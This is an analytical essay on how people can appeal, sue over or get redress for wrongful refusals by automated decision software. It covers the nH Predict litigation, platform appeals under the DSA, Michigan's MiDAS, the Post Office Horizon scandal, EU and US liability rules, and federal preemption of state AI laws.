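The inspector general's findings about naviHealth look damaging. The company handled half of the nursing facility requests in the review and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's reversal rate at 99.7%.

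But these figures concern requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If so, the 97% is evidence of poor decisions at naviHealth, not of a fault in nH Predict. Becker's also reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, and UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either.

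No court has decided whether nH Predict refused anyone's care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that the company broke contracts in which it promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Cigna's customers are making a similar argument about a promised medical director.

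The *Order* (2026) issued by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the tool's source code or data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase which of them was responsible.

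Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class status and says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. One of their theories, set out in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for their plans because they were buying decisions by doctors and got decisions by software. Under this theory, a member could recover the overpayment even if she never appealed a refusal. UnitedHealth wants to respond with a rule that limits lawsuits over prices that have been filed with a regulator.

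### Complaints to social media platforms

Appealing to a social media company usually takes much less effort than appealing to an insurer. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports figures that the European Commission published in February. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or about 30%.

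Users whose complaints fail can go to an outside dispute body. Around 115 million complaints had failed, but Pingen reports that these bodies reviewed only a little over 1,800 cases in the same period, about one for every 64,000 failed complaints. The bodies receive more disputes than they can accept. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 were within its scope. Even 10,000 disputes would be fewer than one for every 11,000 failed complaints.

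Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The Centre received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The figure was 52% for content the platform had removed and 63% for content it had left up but somebody wanted removed.

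The outside body disagrees with platforms more often than not, which is a good reason to doubt the platforms' own reviews. But its cases come from unusually persistent users, so the 59% is not an error rate, and neither is the 95% in nursing care. The body also depends on platforms to supply the disputed material. Eder, Russo and colleagues say in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that limited cooperation and information-sharing by platforms are holding the system back. Two of them work for a dispute body, so they see the problem up close but also have an interest in such bodies playing a larger role.

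Meta's account suspensions in 2025 show what users may face when a platform's appeals process fails. That spring and summer, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had suspended them by mistake, in some cases accusing them of child sexual exploitation. They generally blamed automated moderation. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with its platforms. The BBC reported that Meta restored several accounts after BBC journalists asked about them. A petition against the bans and the appeals process collected more than 27,000 signatures.

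Nobody outside Meta can say how many of the suspensions were wrong, because the public reports come from people who complained. But a user who has to reach a journalist to get an account back has no ordinary recourse. In December 2025 Meta introduced a central support hub and began testing an AI assistant for account problems. It admitted that its support had not always met expectations. By then, users in the EU could take some suspensions to Appeals Centre Europe if the platform had imposed them within the previous six months.

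### Who does not appeal

People can't appeal effectively if they don't know they have the right to. In the Dutch regulator's 2026 survey, nearly two in five respondents did not know of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026).

Suppose 60% of wrongly refused people know they can appeal, half of those realise that software made the decision, and a third of those think an appeal is worth the trouble. Then 10% appeal, as in the first example. If every refusal named the software and linked to an appeal form, up to a third might appeal, and the firm would correct up to 90 of its 300 mistakes instead of 27. The gain would probably be smaller, because people who learn of their rights from a form letter may be less determined than those who already knew.

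The wait can also make an appeal pointless for patients, as it can for a tenant whose apartment has gone to someone else. A patient whose insurer stops paying during her stay in a nursing facility has to leave before she is well or pay the bill herself while she appeals. Medicare's appeals process has five stages, as UnitedHealth Group agrees in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first plaintiff, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth accepts that he, or others on his behalf, appealed, and that it did not cover the care he received after the refusal.

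Medicare patients have help, because a hospital or doctor can appeal on their behalf and may have staff who do little else. A refused tenant or job applicant usually has nobody, so the appeal rate in rented housing or hiring may well be below Medicare's 11.5%. In 2024 the appeal rate ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, which suggests that it depends heavily on what an insurer refuses and how it handles appeals, as well as on how determined patients are.

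### Whether appeals favour the better-off

People with money, education and free time are more likely to appeal. This is Huq's main argument against individual appeals in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the first example are well-off, and the firm's software makes 150 mistakes in each half. If 16% of the well-off appeal and 4% of the rest do, the firm still corrects 27 mistakes, but about 22 of the corrections go to the well-off because they appeal more often.

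Huq also argues that appeals can add mistakes. In a hypothetical wealthy school, an exam formula gives 10 pupils grades that are too low and 90 pupils the grades they deserve, and all 100 families appeal. If a reviewer corrects nine of the low grades but also raises 18 of the correct ones, the school ends up with 19 wrong grades instead of 10. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high, so pupils the formula favoured keep their advantage.

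He proposes changing what people can appeal against. A person should be able to complain that the whole system works badly, and the complaint should lead to a compulsory audit or an investigation by an ombudsman. The designers would have to justify their choices in light of the best technology available.

One of Huq's examples fits this remedy well. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in claims. By 2015 the software had labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, and about 85% of those findings were false. The agency's revenue from penalties and similar charges rose from $3 million to $69 million. An audit in the first few months could have prevented most of the false findings, whereas thousands of separate appeals would have exposed the pattern slowly, if at all.

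But the example also weakens his claim that people add errors. When staff worked with MiDAS, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. That is terrible, but it is roughly half the rate of the software alone. (The two sets of claims may have differed in other ways.)

Defenders of individual appeals can reply that a firm should use each successful appeal to find other people affected by the same problem. This is much easier with software than with people. Nobody can list all the applicants a manager misjudged because he was tired, but a screening firm that matched eviction records by name alone can search its files for every record whose date of birth differs from the applicant's.

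Suppose 200 of the firm's 300 mistakes come from that one fault. If 10% of the people affected appeal and 90% of those who appeal win, about 18 of the 200 win their appeals. If the firm then traces the cause and reopens every affected case, it corrects all 200, plus the nine of the other 100 that are won on appeal. That leaves 91 mistakes uncorrected instead of 273. People who never appealed benefit too, whatever their income. This works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects only five people, the chance that at least one of them appeals and wins is about 38%.

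Michigan did something like this after a federal lawsuit. The agency reviewed tens of thousands of its fraud findings and had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. It took years, which suggests that firms and agencies won't reopen old cases unless someone makes them. A firm that quietly pays the 18 winners without fixing the fault saves the cost of paying the other 182. A duty to look for the cause after a successful appeal would prevent this, and regulators could enforce it by asking what the firm changed after each successful appeal. Eder and colleagues propose a milder version for social media, in which outside dispute bodies give feedback to the platforms.

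Huq's audits and individual appeals are therefore suited to different errors. An audit can find faults nobody has noticed, and it doesn't depend on who complains, but it is unlikely to find a single false record like Catherine Taylor's.

### When software writes or judges the appeal

Language models have made it much easier to write an appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health draft letters for American patients, and anyone can ask a general chatbot to do the same. This could narrow the gap that worries Huq, because people no longer need to write official letters well themselves. But these tools don't help people who never learn that they can appeal, and a letter that cites an invented medical study may hurt a patient's case.

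According to PPC Land, the European Data Protection Board warned in July 2026 that the volume of complaints, driven partly by AI, was stretching the resources of data protection authorities.

More appeals can still do good, even if reviewers do worse under the load. Suppose half of the 1,000 refused people appeal, instead of a tenth. The reviewers have five times as much work and find only 50% of the mistakes put to them, down from 90%. They correct 75 wrong refusals, up from 27. But 350 of the appeals come from people the firm refused correctly. If the reviewers wrongly let in 10% of those, they make 35 new mistakes, and the net gain is 40, double the earlier 20. If they get careless and let in 20%, they make 70 new mistakes, and the net gain falls to 5.

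A firm with five times as many appeals will want software to judge them too. The second program may repeat the first one's mistake. If both wrongly find an eviction in the tenant's file, the appeal achieves nothing. Buying the second program from another company may not help much, given the evidence that different language models tend to make the same errors. The second program needs information the first one lacked, such as the court record or the tenant's own statement.

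A firm could also let software grant appeals but never reject them. UnitedHealth says it applies a similar rule to its care coordinators, who can approve care but must send possible refusals to a doctor. In the tenant's case, a program could compare the two dates of birth and reverse the refusal within seconds, and a person would read any appeals it could not grant. But the firm would have to check a sample of the appeals the software granted, because people who write appeals with a chatbot could quickly learn which claims the software accepts.

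## How fault is proved and punished

If the screening firm rejects the hypothetical tenant's complaint, or takes so long that the apartment goes to someone else, she can sue. The firm put another woman's eviction on her file, but that error alone doesn't prove her case, because the law requires reasonable procedures, not perfect records. She has to prove how the firm matched the record to her and that a careful firm would have done it differently. She has only a refusal email, while the firm holds the rest of the evidence.

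### Evidence that only the firm holds

A court can order a firm to hand over documents, but only after someone has sued, and the firm can resist. In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the nH Predict software, the court did not order the company to produce documents about the software until more than two years after the case began.

The software may have changed by the time the case reaches court. A firm that tightened its matching rule in June can truthfully show a court in December that its current system wouldn't confuse the two women. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs. If nobody kept the old version, the plaintiff's expert can't rerun her application on it either.

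Sometimes no log of a decision exists, though logs cost little to store. A record of one decision (the data, the software version, the score, the threshold and anything a reviewer did) might take up 20 kilobytes. A million such records would fill 20 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping old versions of the software working costs more, and privacy law discourages firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but that duty has been postponed until December 2027. Six months is also short for a lawsuit, since few reach the exchange of evidence by then.

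### Horizon and the computer that was always right

The worst example of this imbalance comes from British post offices. Subpostmasters ran local branches as independent businesses, and from 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

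Civil courts made the same mistake. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself, argued that Horizon was wrong, and lost in 2007. The judge also ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

A High Court case that began in 2018 finally proved that errors in Horizon had made it show losses that never happened, as Computer Weekly recounts. Hundreds of people have since had their convictions overturned, most through a special act of Parliament in 2024.

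English law had made these errors hard to prove. Section 69 of a 1984 act had required a party relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer worked correctly unless somebody shows otherwise. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right".

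Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut this presumption, and the other side must then prove the record reliable. But a subpostmaster had to find that evidence inside a system he could not inspect. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists obstacles including reluctant disclosure, prohibitive cost, and judges and lawyers who know little about software.

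The presumption can mislead a court even when the software is very accurate. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches, 50 of which have a thief. It detects all 50 and wrongly shows a shortfall in only 1% of the honest branches. That produces about 100 false shortfalls, so two out of three accused subpostmasters are innocent. A court that asks only whether the software usually works will convict most of those innocent people.

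Some lawyers blame the Post Office for not disclosing the faults it knew about. They argue that defendants could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had obeyed the existing rules, which is probably true of many cases. But the Post Office also had little reason to look for faults before prosecuting, because of the presumption, and it couldn't disclose faults it hadn't found.

### Where reform of the presumption stands

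The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the findings of fraud-detection programs, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Probable Futures, a university research project, told the ministry that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

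In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron asked how the law can leave computer evidence unexamined if it is going to be everywhere. She was answering the standard objection that, because nearly every criminal case now involves computer evidence, requiring proof each time would cause long delays.

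An amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti moved in the House of Lords in March 2026 largely answers the objection. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence without further proof if nobody challenged it, or if nobody reasonably could. In other cases, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot described a letter from the minister, according to which French law requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He pointed out that courts in both countries continue to function.

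The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The bill became law on May 8 (UK Parliament, 2026). New rules could make prosecutors disclose more and give defendants a proper chance to challenge a system, but Arbuthnot pointed out that the presumption itself would survive. He also asked what would happen in civil cases, which matter more to a refused tenant or a removed driver than the criminal rules do.

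The Post Office still contests some cases over its accounting software. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that it had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the Horizon cases, and that it was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks (his speech is on Parallel Parliament).

American federal courts have considered a narrower change. Proposed Rule 707 would require a party offering a machine's output without an expert witness to show that the output met the reliability test for expert testimony (U.S. Courts, 2025). A landlord who offered the tenant's score of 412 as proof that she was a bad risk would then have to defend the formula's reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now, but the Advisory Committee has revised the text and plans to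 study it further.

### Europe's attempts to shift the burden

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who sue over another party's fault. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the firm refused, the court would have presumed that the firm had broken its duty of care.

The second presumption concerned causation. Suppose an employer feeds hiring software irrelevant data, in breach of the AI Act, and the software rejects a good applicant. She can prove the breach and the rejection but not that one led to the other. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, and the employer would have had to prove otherwise. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier.

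The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have left national law to decide which losses count, and some countries, including Germany, generally don't compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. So even if the directive had passed, some people refused loans would have found their claims easier to prove but still received no compensation.

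The new Product Liability Directive has passed, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut that defect or link.

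These presumptions would help a refused applicant, but the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If faulty hospital software sends a patient home too early and she falls, breaks her hip and misses €4,000 in wages, she can claim the wages because they follow from an injury. A courier who loses €4,000 because faulty software closed his account gets nothing under the directive. He might try to claim if the closure made him clinically depressed, but he would have to persuade a judge that the software was unsafe and that its fault had made him ill.

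Discrimination law has done better without any special rules for AI. Once a claimant in the EU shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss, where employees could not tell how their pay was set. Women there needed only to show that they earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, and Danfoss then had to prove that the system did not discriminate. People ran that system, but the same rule works for software. But it requires figures for a group, which a single rejected applicant rarely has. The Court held in 2012 that such an applicant has no right to see the employer's information about the person it hired, but that a flat refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer.

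### Damages under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach. The firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, and the Court of Justice held in a 2024 case that blaming an employee who ignored instructions is not enough. This is close to vicarious liability, and it applies however the decision was made, as long as the firm broke the GDPR.

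The claimant still has to prove the loss and its cause. Suppose a platform illegally lets software remove a courier who earns €600 a week, and he loses €6,000 because it takes him ten weeks to find other work. The breach was leaving the decision to software, so the platform will reply that a person would have removed him too. If the court requires him to show that a person would more likely than not have kept him, and it puts the chance at 45%, he gets none of his lost income. To succeed, he needs the same evidence about his conduct that he would have needed in an appeal.

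Claims for distress are easier to prove but usually small. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage need not be serious, but also that compensation may not be used to punish. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be enough for people who had lost control of their data in a leak of Facebook profiles. Hardly anybody would hire a lawyer to recover €100, so such claims make sense only when many people bring them together.

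A regulator can impose a much larger sum without proving anyone's individual loss, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Uber €825 million, but the money goes to the state. Colorado and California give victims an even smaller role. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new duties, and before California's SB 947 passed, legislators removed the provision that let workers sue for damages. An official can look for patterns that no applicant could see, but has to choose which of thousands of complaints to pursue.

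### What it takes to deter a firm

Suppose a law requires a firm to give each rejected applicant a proper review, which costs $40. The penalty for skipping one is $500, and officials catch 2% of violations. The expected penalty is $10 (0.02 × $500), so a firm that looks only at penalties will skip the review and save $30 each time, on average. Plenty of firms obey the law anyway, or fear bad publicity, but they have to compete with firms that skip reviews.

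In general, the penalty has to be at least the cost of complying divided by the chance of being caught:

| Change | Penalty per violation | Chance of paying it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 2% | $10 |
| Larger penalties | $2,000 | 2% | $40 |
| More inspections | $500 | 8% | $40 |
| One successful lawsuit covers 100 applicants | $500 | 87% | $434 |

The last row assumes that each of 100 applicants harmed by the same fault has a separate 2% chance of suing and winning. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and if that applicant's lawsuit covers everyone, the firm pays for all 100. Such lawsuits work particularly well against software, because one fault harms many people in the same way.

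In a real case, the credit bureau TransUnion made a mistake much like the one on the tenant's file. It sold businesses an alert that a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2005 it confused Sandra Cortez, who was trying to buy a car, with a Colombian woman 27 years younger. She sued and ended up with $150,000, a small sum for TransUnion. In 2011 the company was still matching people to the list by first and last name alone, and another car buyer, Sergio Ramirez, sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The jury awarded more than $60 million.

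In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the case against TransUnion, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to a business during the period at issue had suffered a concrete harm from the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files but could not sue over it in federal court. The ruling makes it harder to use a lawsuit to get a fault fixed before someone loses a car or an apartment because of it.

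### Whether people should be able to sue

The $434 in the table is more than ten times the cost of a review, and it may exceed the harm. Businesses fear penalties larger than the harm, and a 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans gave them good reason. It lets people sue for $1,000 per careless violation and $5,000 per reckless one, and in 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 employees. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois because the dog recognises faces. A screening firm that faced similar sums might withdraw software that was fairer than the letting agents who would replace it.

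Lawsuits can also pay out regardless of merit. A firm that has a 10% chance of losing $10 million, and would spend $2 million on its defence, should settle for anything under $3 million. Even if the claim were worthless, the firm would save money by settling for $1.5 million, as plaintiffs' lawyers and clients with weak claims know.

Lawsuits are expensive even for the winners. The case that exposed Horizon was a private suit by 555 subpostmasters. The Post Office settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, but lawyers and the investors who funded the claim took most of it, leaving about £20,000 for each claimant.

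Still, without that lawsuit the convictions might have stood. The government owned the Post Office and prosecutors had relied on Horizon, so no official was eager to find out that it was faulty. Officials also change their priorities, as the federal retreat from disparate-impact cases showed. If Colorado elects an attorney general with no interest in automated decisions, its residents will have rights that nobody enforces.

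The objection about cost is a better argument for limiting damages than for banning lawsuits. In 2024 Illinois changed its law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. For White Castle, that would reduce the maximum damages from $17 billion to $47.5 million, which is still enough to make a company get its employees' consent. Worthless claims are harder to prevent, but a firm that kept a good log could get many of them dismissed early, which would give it a reason to keep one.

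### The federal effort to override state laws

Many of these remedies come from the states, but the Trump administration wants a single national policy. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, it set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and complained that a Colorado law might force models to produce false results, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*.

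The president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration has turned to the courts. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act, as reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected, among other things, that the act let firms treat groups differently to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

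In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal that month singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The commission's theory could threaten a law that made firms adjust scores to reduce bias. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to give reasons or a review, because telling the tenant her score does not alter it, and removing a stranger's eviction makes it more accurate.

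Only Congress could override state laws across the board, and it has been trying. In November 2025, Republicans sought to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A June 2026 draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has passed none of these proposals.

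Supporters reasonably argue that a developer can't easily build fifty versions of one product. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that critics fear weaker accountability and consumer protection. The effect on people who have been refused something would depend on the law's wording. A law that overrode only rules on "development" might remove the Colorado developer's duty to supply instructions for human review, but leave the landlord's duty to offer that review. The landlord would then have to review a score that nobody was obliged to explain to him. A broader override could remove both duties, and perhaps AB 316, California's ban on blaming the AI.

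A new federal duty of care would replace some of this for a tenant in Denver only if someone could enforce it for her. If the final bill left enforcement to federal officials, she would have to rely on an agency in Washington that probably has larger concerns, instead of an attorney general who might take up her case. She could still bring her best claim, over the eviction record, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, lets her sue.
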